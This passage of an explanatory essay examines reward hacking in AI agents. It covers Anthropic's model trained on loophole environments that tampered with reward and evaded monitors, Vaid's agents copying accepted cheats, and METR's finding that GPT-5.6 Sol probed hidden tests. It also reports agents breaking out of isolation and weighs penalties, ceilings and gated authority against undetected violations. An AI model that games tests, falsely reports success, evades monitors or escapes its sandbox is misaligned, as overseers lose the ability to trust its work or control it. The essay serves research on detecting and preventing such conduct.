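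The 10 per cent includes broken tasks and wrong settings as well as loopholes. It shows how much needed repair, but Anthropic did not give rates of cheating before and after the repairs. In a later assessment of the security incidents, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had declined from one model to the next and suggested that updated training environments had caused the decline. This is weak evidence that the repairs worked, because successive models differ in many other ways.

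Better evidence comes from an experiment by Anthropic. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes how the company trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of its large models, on 80 of its own environments with known loopholes left open. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitors. The researchers found no sign that its goals included preserving itself, sabotaging research or gaining reward beyond the current task. The same model had not behaved this way before the training, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), so the loopholes are the likely cause.

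The model misbehaved in a narrower range of situations than in the 2025 study. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* points out that it behaved no worse than an ordinary model when nothing suggested it was being graded. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to help by saying they would grade the answer.

Anthropic chose the 80 environments for their loopholes, so the model had far more opportunity to cheat than it would in normal training. The experiment shows that heavy exposure to faulty scoring can do serious harm, but it does not measure how much a developer would gain by reducing the share of faulty environments from, for example, 10 to 5 per cent.

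### Copying a colleague's accepted cheat

Cheating can also spread between models that are no longer being trained. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on coding agents with fixed weights. Each problem included one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

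Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell only from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats still cheated.

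The label may have made such a difference because agents treat an accepted cheat as a sign of what the system allows. Many agents copied the cheat even when the reviewer had rejected it, perhaps because it gave them code that worked. If so, deleting rejected cheats from the shared file might work better than labelling them, but Vaid did not test this.

The wording of the task also had a large effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that saw an empty team file and was not told this. Khalifa and colleagues similarly told their models that they would be rewarded only if the test passed, which may have contributed to the high cheating rates in the number game.

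Telling agents that a test is faulty takes less work than repairing it. A note saying so reduced copying from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. A warning from an honest teammate worked if it came early enough. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had already accepted.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This does not establish a general difference between companies, because Vaid tested only one Claude model and cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

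The 94 per cent comes from an extreme situation in which agents could pass only by cheating. Agents should cheat less when honest work can succeed. The agents in those teams produced the first cheats themselves, but Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the other experiments, so those experiments do not show how often one would arise in practice. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, which would also reject cheats that pass a faulty visible test.

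### How the scoring of cheats changes a result

Hidden tests also need protection. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

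METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, this is the length of task, measured by the time a person needs, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
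|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The way METR counts cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50 per cent. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, three fail and four are cheats. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the cheats count as failures, 50 per cent if METR discards them and 70 per cent if they count as successes. Discarding the cheats also left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate is very uncertain.

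The usual method suits a customer who wants work done within the rules. It can understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if the loopholes had been closed. Counting cheats as successes overstates the model's ability, since finding the expected answer in a hidden file is little evidence that it can write the program. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

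METR also thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, which fits Vaid's results. To get better estimates, METR would therefore have to repair the tasks and test different instructions, because no rule for scoring the existing attempts can show what the model would have done without the loopholes.

Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can teach a model to hide its cheating, so a developer that sees less of it after such training still has to find out why. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. METR would be more worried if a later model showed much less misconduct, unless it had enough access to OpenAI's internal systems to check that the model had not merely learned to avoid detection.

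## Penalty weights, constraints and gates for AI agents

In the number game, the developer set a *penalty weight*, the number of points deducted for each cheat. A developer can instead set a *constraint*, here a ceiling on how often cheating may occur, and let the training algorithm work out the deduction. A developer can also use a *gate*, which holds back a reward, a tool or a permission until the agent has met some condition.

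### A weight or a ceiling

Let *R* be a model's average score per task and *C* its average number of violations per task. With a penalty weight *w*, training looks for the behaviour that maximises

*R* − *wC*.

With a ceiling *d*, it looks for the behaviour with the highest *R* among those that satisfy

*C* ≤ *d*.

In Weitzman's terms, the weight sets a price on violations and the ceiling fixes their amount.

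In practice, the algorithm often enforces a ceiling through a weight that it keeps adjusting. After each round of training it replaces *w* with

max(0, *w* + *α*(*C* − *d*)),

where *α* sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises while violations exceed the ceiling. While they are below it, the weight falls, though never below zero. Mathematicians call this adjustable weight a Lagrange multiplier.

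A developer who knew where the multiplier would settle could usually fix the weight at that value from the start and get the same behaviour. The exception is when two kinds of behaviour do equally well at that weight, because the weight then doesn't determine which one the model learns. The harder problem is that the right value depends on how much the model gains from a violation, which can change during training.

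### When the shortcut gets better

Suppose honest work scores 6 and breaks no rule. A shortcut scores 9 but breaks a rule on 30 per cent of tasks, so *C* is 0.3. With a penalty weight of *w*, the shortcut is worth 9 − 0.3*w*, which is less than 6 if *w* is above 10. A developer who sets *w* at 15 seems to have a comfortable margin.

If the model later learns to score 12 with the shortcut, the penalty weight has to exceed 20 to keep honest work ahead. At a weight of 15, the shortcut scores 7.5 after the penalty, which is again more than honest work scores. A ceiling of 0.05 on rule-breaking still excludes the shortcut, because it breaks the rule as often as before.

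| Shortcut's score | Violations detected | Measured violations per task | Weight needed | Ceiling of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | All | 0.3 | Above 10 | Excludes the shortcut |
| 12 | All | 0.3 | Above 20 | Excludes the shortcut |
| 9 | One in ten | 0.03 | Above 100 | Allows it |
| 12 | One in ten | 0.03 | Above 200 | Allows it |

Both methods fail if the developer detects only a tenth of the violations. The measured rate of 0.03 is then below the ceiling, so the multiplier falls towards zero and the penalty disappears. A developer who knew the detection rate could lower the ceiling to 0.005. But the detection rate is hard to know, and training may favour violations that go undetected.

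A ceiling on the average also lets the model use the shortcut some of the time. A model that used it on one task in six would have exactly 0.05 violations per task, which meets the ceiling. The multiplier can produce the same average over time. Suppose *α* is 20 and the weight is 9.5, so the shortcut still earns more reward than honest work. The excess of 0.25 violations per task raises the weight to 14.5, and the model stops using the shortcut. The weight then falls by 1 in each round until, after five rounds, it is back at 9.5 and the model uses the shortcut again. If the shortcut's score rises to 12, the weight moves up to cycle between 19.5 and 24.5 without the developer adjusting it.

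Real training changes a model more gradually, but the finished model's behavior could still depend on when training stops. If the model must never break a rule, the developer needs a limit that applies to every task, such as software that blocks the action.

### Tests in small environments

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) simulated a cleaning robot on a 25-cell grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug, and a cheap sensor counts the cells that look clean. A robot trained on the sensor's score alone hid two patches and delivered none. A second robot lost 2 points for each patch it hid and for any dirt it was still carrying when its 40 steps ran out. It hid nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

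The robots differed in their training as well as in the deduction. The second trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations and the robot's results drifted back towards those of the first, so the deduction alone was probably not enough.

Osei says the second robot abandoned no dirt, but the paper's totals show that it picked up one patch and never delivered it. The timing of the deduction may explain this. The robot's training discounted later points by 5 per cent per step, so a 2-point deduction at least 14 steps away counted for less than the 1 point for picking up dirt now.

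Osei calls the method constrained reinforcement learning, but the penalty weight stayed at 2 throughout. Osei also worked out what a hard cap on gaming would guarantee. In this grid, the rise in the sensor's score equals the dirt delivered plus the number of gaming events, so if software ended the episode after *K* such events, deliveries could fall short of the sensor's gain by at most *K*. A robot that never moved would also meet this guarantee, so the cap does not ensure any cleaning. Osei did not train a robot under the cap, and all the training used a single layout.

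A direct comparison of a penalty with a ceiling comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. They worked with language models trained on scores from a *reward model*, a second program that predicts which answers people will prefer. A language model can exploit its errors by padding its answers or by refusing harmless requests. Beigi and colleagues reconstructed the scoring from the model's behaviour, split it into features, and flagged those that contributed unusually heavily to the scores of known examples of gaming. They then retrained the model in several ways:

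| | Before | Ignore flagged features | Fixed penalty on them | Ceiling on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the score and a reference measure of quality | 1.86 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Answers both longer and worse than alternatives | 42% | 21% | 16% | 15% |
| Harmless requests refused | 23.4% | 10.8% | 8.2% | 8.8% |

The penalty and the ceiling did about equally well, as theory predicts when the fixed weight suits the task. With the ceiling, the researchers didn't have to find that weight. A ceiling should do better when the shortcut begins to earn more reward after the developer has set the weight, but the experiment did not test that case.

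Both methods also relied on the same flagged features, so they would miss the same gaming. Beigi and colleagues needed about 100 to 500 labelled examples to find those features, so somebody must already know what the gaming looks like.

Training can also guard against gaming that nobody has identified. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from an existing way of behaving, such as that of a current traffic controller. They assume that, in the situations it meets, the score has a correlation of *r* with what the designer really wants. Many true goals fit that assumption, and training prepares for the worst of them. If the existing behaviour has an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the guaranteed improvement is

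*rS* − √(1 − *r*²) √(*D* − *S*²),

where *S* is the new behaviour's average score and *D* measures how far it departs from the old behaviour.

Suppose *r* is 0.6. A cautious change with *S* = 1 and *D* = 1.25 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.2. A bold change with *S* = 2 and *D* = 13 scores twice as high, but its guarantee is −1.2, so it could be much worse than changing nothing.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments, including traffic control, pandemic policy and language-model training, with five runs in each. In the traffic task, the score rewarded vehicle speed, while the true goal counted commuting time. Their method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that also penalised departures from existing behaviour, and its results on the true goal remained competitive. A version that assumed the designer knew every relevant feature of the goal did worse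 when the true goal included features missing from training.

The guarantee depends on *r*, which a designer can't measure without knowing the true goal. Liu and colleagues tried several values of *r* and kept the one with the best worst-case result, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring. Their averages leave out runs in which a trained system entered situations that the old behaviour never reached, which are the situations where a designer knows least about the true goal. They reported separately how often this happened.

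These experiments don't show how a multiplier behaves when a large model keeps discovering new shortcuts over months of training. They also don't show whether a penalised model would switch to violations its detector misses, because the detector was perfect in both the cleaning grid and the number game.

### Paying only after a check

A developer can make the whole reward depend on passing a check, but this may deter less than expected. In the earlier example, a perfect check would cancel the reward on the 30 per cent of tasks where the shortcut breaks a rule. The shortcut would still earn 9 on the rest, an average of 6.3 across all tasks, compared with 6 for honest work. Deterrence here requires a penalty of more than 10 points per violation, and withholding the reward removes only 9, so the developer would have to add a deduction for failing the check.

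There is also a theoretical case for all-or-nothing rewards. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a model that must stay close to its original behaviour, which developers often require to keep it fluent. Suppose the model gives a politically slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the developer uses those values as rewards, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23 per cent, and the average value to the user is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3, the share rises to 69 per cent and the average value is 1.69.

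Wang and colleagues prove that if rewards must lie between zero and some maximum, the best scheme gives no reward for answers below a threshold and the maximum for those above it. The right threshold equals the average value of the answers the model ends up giving. A model answering separate questions can't shift results between periods, as a salesperson can by moving a deal into another quarter. However, the proof assumes that the developer can score each answer's real value. A model that successfully fakes that score gets the maximum reward.

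Several checks are harder to game than one if they don't all miss the same false reports. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes rewarding AI assistants with computing resources for verified results and derives a limit on gaming from the number of checks. If two independent checks each catch half of all false reports, a quarter of false reports go undetected.

In general, this limits only the share of false reports that get past the checks, although Su presents it as a limit on the share of reported successes that are false. Suppose an agent completes 20 tasks and falsely reports success on another 80. If the checks let through a quarter of the false reports, 20 of the 40 accepted reports are false. To work out the share of accepted reports that are false, a developer therefore also needs to know how often the agent tries to cheat.

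### Multitask theory applied to AI agents

Economists' models of incentives may apply to AI agents, especially when one agent delegates work to others. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that a supervising agent can't see everything its subordinates have read or done, and argue that the subordinates' goals may conflict with its own. They borrow a distinction from mechanism design between rules that limit the possible outcomes and rules that attach payments to them. For an AI agent, a permission check is a rule of the first kind, and a training score is a rule of the second.

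*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. In the model, an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, but the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent's behaviour partly follows the evaluation and partly the principal's real priorities.

For example, suppose a principal cares equally about whether code passes its tests and whether it is easy to maintain, but evaluates only the tests. If the agent follows the evaluation and the principal's priorities equally, it gives tests a weight of 1 and ease of maintenance a weight of ½. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80 per cent of its effort on tests. An even split would be best, so the principal loses about 5 per cent of the attainable value.

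Wang and Huang offer proofs of two propositions:

- An agent never puts more effort into an unevaluated aspect than the principal would want, and the principal loses some value as a result. (The proof of a strict loss needs every aspect to deserve some effort.)
- As an agent gains tools, the share of quality that the evaluation covers falls towards zero, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

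The second proposition counts pairs of tools, because an agent can use each tool correctly and still combine them badly. If a fifth of all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 19 aspects of quality and 100 tools create at least 1,090. An evaluation that covered one aspect per tool would cover at most 53 per cent of the aspects for 10 tools and 9 per cent for 100.

Wang and Huang conclude that gaming must grow without limit, but their first proposition does not establish that lower coverage increases distortion, which their conclusion requires. If the coding example had 100 equally valuable aspects and the evaluation still covered one, the loss would fall from 5 to 0.5 per cent, because the agent would overdo only that one aspect. If 99 per cent of the agent's behaviour followed the evaluation, the same change would raise the loss from 29 to 80 per cent. The danger of adding tools therefore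 depends heavily on how well the agent serves unmeasured goals.

They also argue that a single overall score gives the least control because it covers only one dimension. That is true of a badly weighted score, but a single score that gives every activity its true value causes no distortion (see the earlier discussion of the angle θ).

Wang and Huang also conjecture that an agent above some level of capability would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate, and that around that level a more capable agent could leave the principal worse off. Their argument assumes that evaluation covers less as agents become more capable, and they have not proved that the benefit of manipulation keeps growing relative to its cost. They report no experiments, but suggest giving the same model more tools and checking whether the unevaluated parts of its work get worse.

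A designer also can't list every violation in advance. In a 2018 paper, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract that leaves most situations out. If an employer pays someone to carry boxes across a room and a vase stands in the way, the employee knows not to knock it over. Courts and social norms fill in what the contract omits, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has nothing comparable to draw on. A ceiling on violations is incomplete in the same way, because it covers only the violations that somebody thought to count.

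### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

The economic models assume that an AI agent tries to earn its reward. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner objected that reward changes a system's habits during training without necessarily becoming something the system wants. Biscuits can teach a dog to sit, for example, without making it try to open the biscuit tin. Even the model that Anthropic trained on known loopholes showed no sign of wanting reward beyond its task.

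Wang and Huang reply that their model requires only that the agent behave as if it were maximising something. They suggest testing this by varying how much computing an agent may use and how much of it each kind of effort uses, then checking whether the agent's choices are consistent with one another. This defence is reasonable for predicting behaviour in familiar conditions, but weaker for their conjectures, which concern agents more capable than any that developers have tested.

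The objection matters less for penalties during training, because a deduction makes a violation less likely even if the model does not aim to earn points. This works only if the model commits the violation during training and the developer detects it.

The effect of promising a model rewards after training is more doubtful. Su ran 240 trials with two language models on 60 tasks and found that adding incentive language to the instructions had no detectable effect on verified success. Giving the models more computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, but at 4.8 times the cost. The extra spending would have paid for itself only if success had started below about 21 per cent. This comparison does not show that the models worked harder to earn the resources.

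### Extending authority with a verified record

A tool that an agent doesn't have is a restriction that works whatever the agent is pursuing. The cost, as with the bans in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, is the useful work that the tool would have made possible. Su proposes reducing that cost by starting an assistant with little authority and extending it as its verified record grows:

| Level | What the agent may do | Condition |
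|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read files, mail and calendars | None |
| 1 | Write drafts | One verified review period |
| 2 | Send messages and invitations | Reputation of at least 0.7 and no incidents |
| 3 | Run code, change files and use paid services | Reputation of at least 0.8 and money in reserve |
| 4 | Spend money, sign, delete and contact outsiders | A person approves each action |

The reputation score runs from 0 to 1 and combines success, speed, cost and audit results. The agent loses authority after a verified incident. Su stresses that the software connecting the agent to its tools must enforce each level of authority, because an agent told not to send messages can still send them.

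Enforcement in software can fail too. METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026.

A good record on minor tasks may also be weak evidence of how an agent will handle major ones. An agent could draft emails well for months and still handle a payment badly, or behave differently once it had something to gain. The top level in Su's scheme allows for this by requiring a person's approval however good the agent's record is.

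Su tested the full scheme only in simulation, in 20 runs of 3,000 tasks each. The returns below are the value of completed tasks divided by the cost of computing, delay and checking.

| Scheme | Return | Tasks completed | Reported successes that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed resources, no bonus | 7.09 | 54% | 33% |
| Bonus for reported success | 7.12 | 55% | 33% |
| Bonus for verified success | 5.06 | 63% | 15% |
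| Full scheme | 16.67 | 81% | 12% |

Checking every task cut false reports by more than half, and the extra successes were worth more than the added cost. The return still fell because costs rose by about 63 per cent, while the value of completed tasks rose by only about 16 per cent. The full scheme did better by matching computing resources and checks to the value of each task.

Much of this result follows from how Su programmed the simulated agent. Its tendency to report false successes depended on how closely the principal checked, not on the size of the bonus, so an unverified bonus could not have made it less honest. Under the full scheme, Su also gave the agent an extra motive to work and more concern for its future, and a real model might have neither.

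The simulation is weakest as evidence for gradual authority. In the other schemes the agent stayed at level 2 and could not complete tasks that required a higher level. Under the full scheme it earned two promotions per run on average, and its success on the most complex tasks rose from 14 to 88 per cent. Some of that gain came from having more authority, and the returns exclude any damage the agent might do with it. A better test would compare real agents that earn their authority with agents that have it from the start, and count the incidents in both groups.
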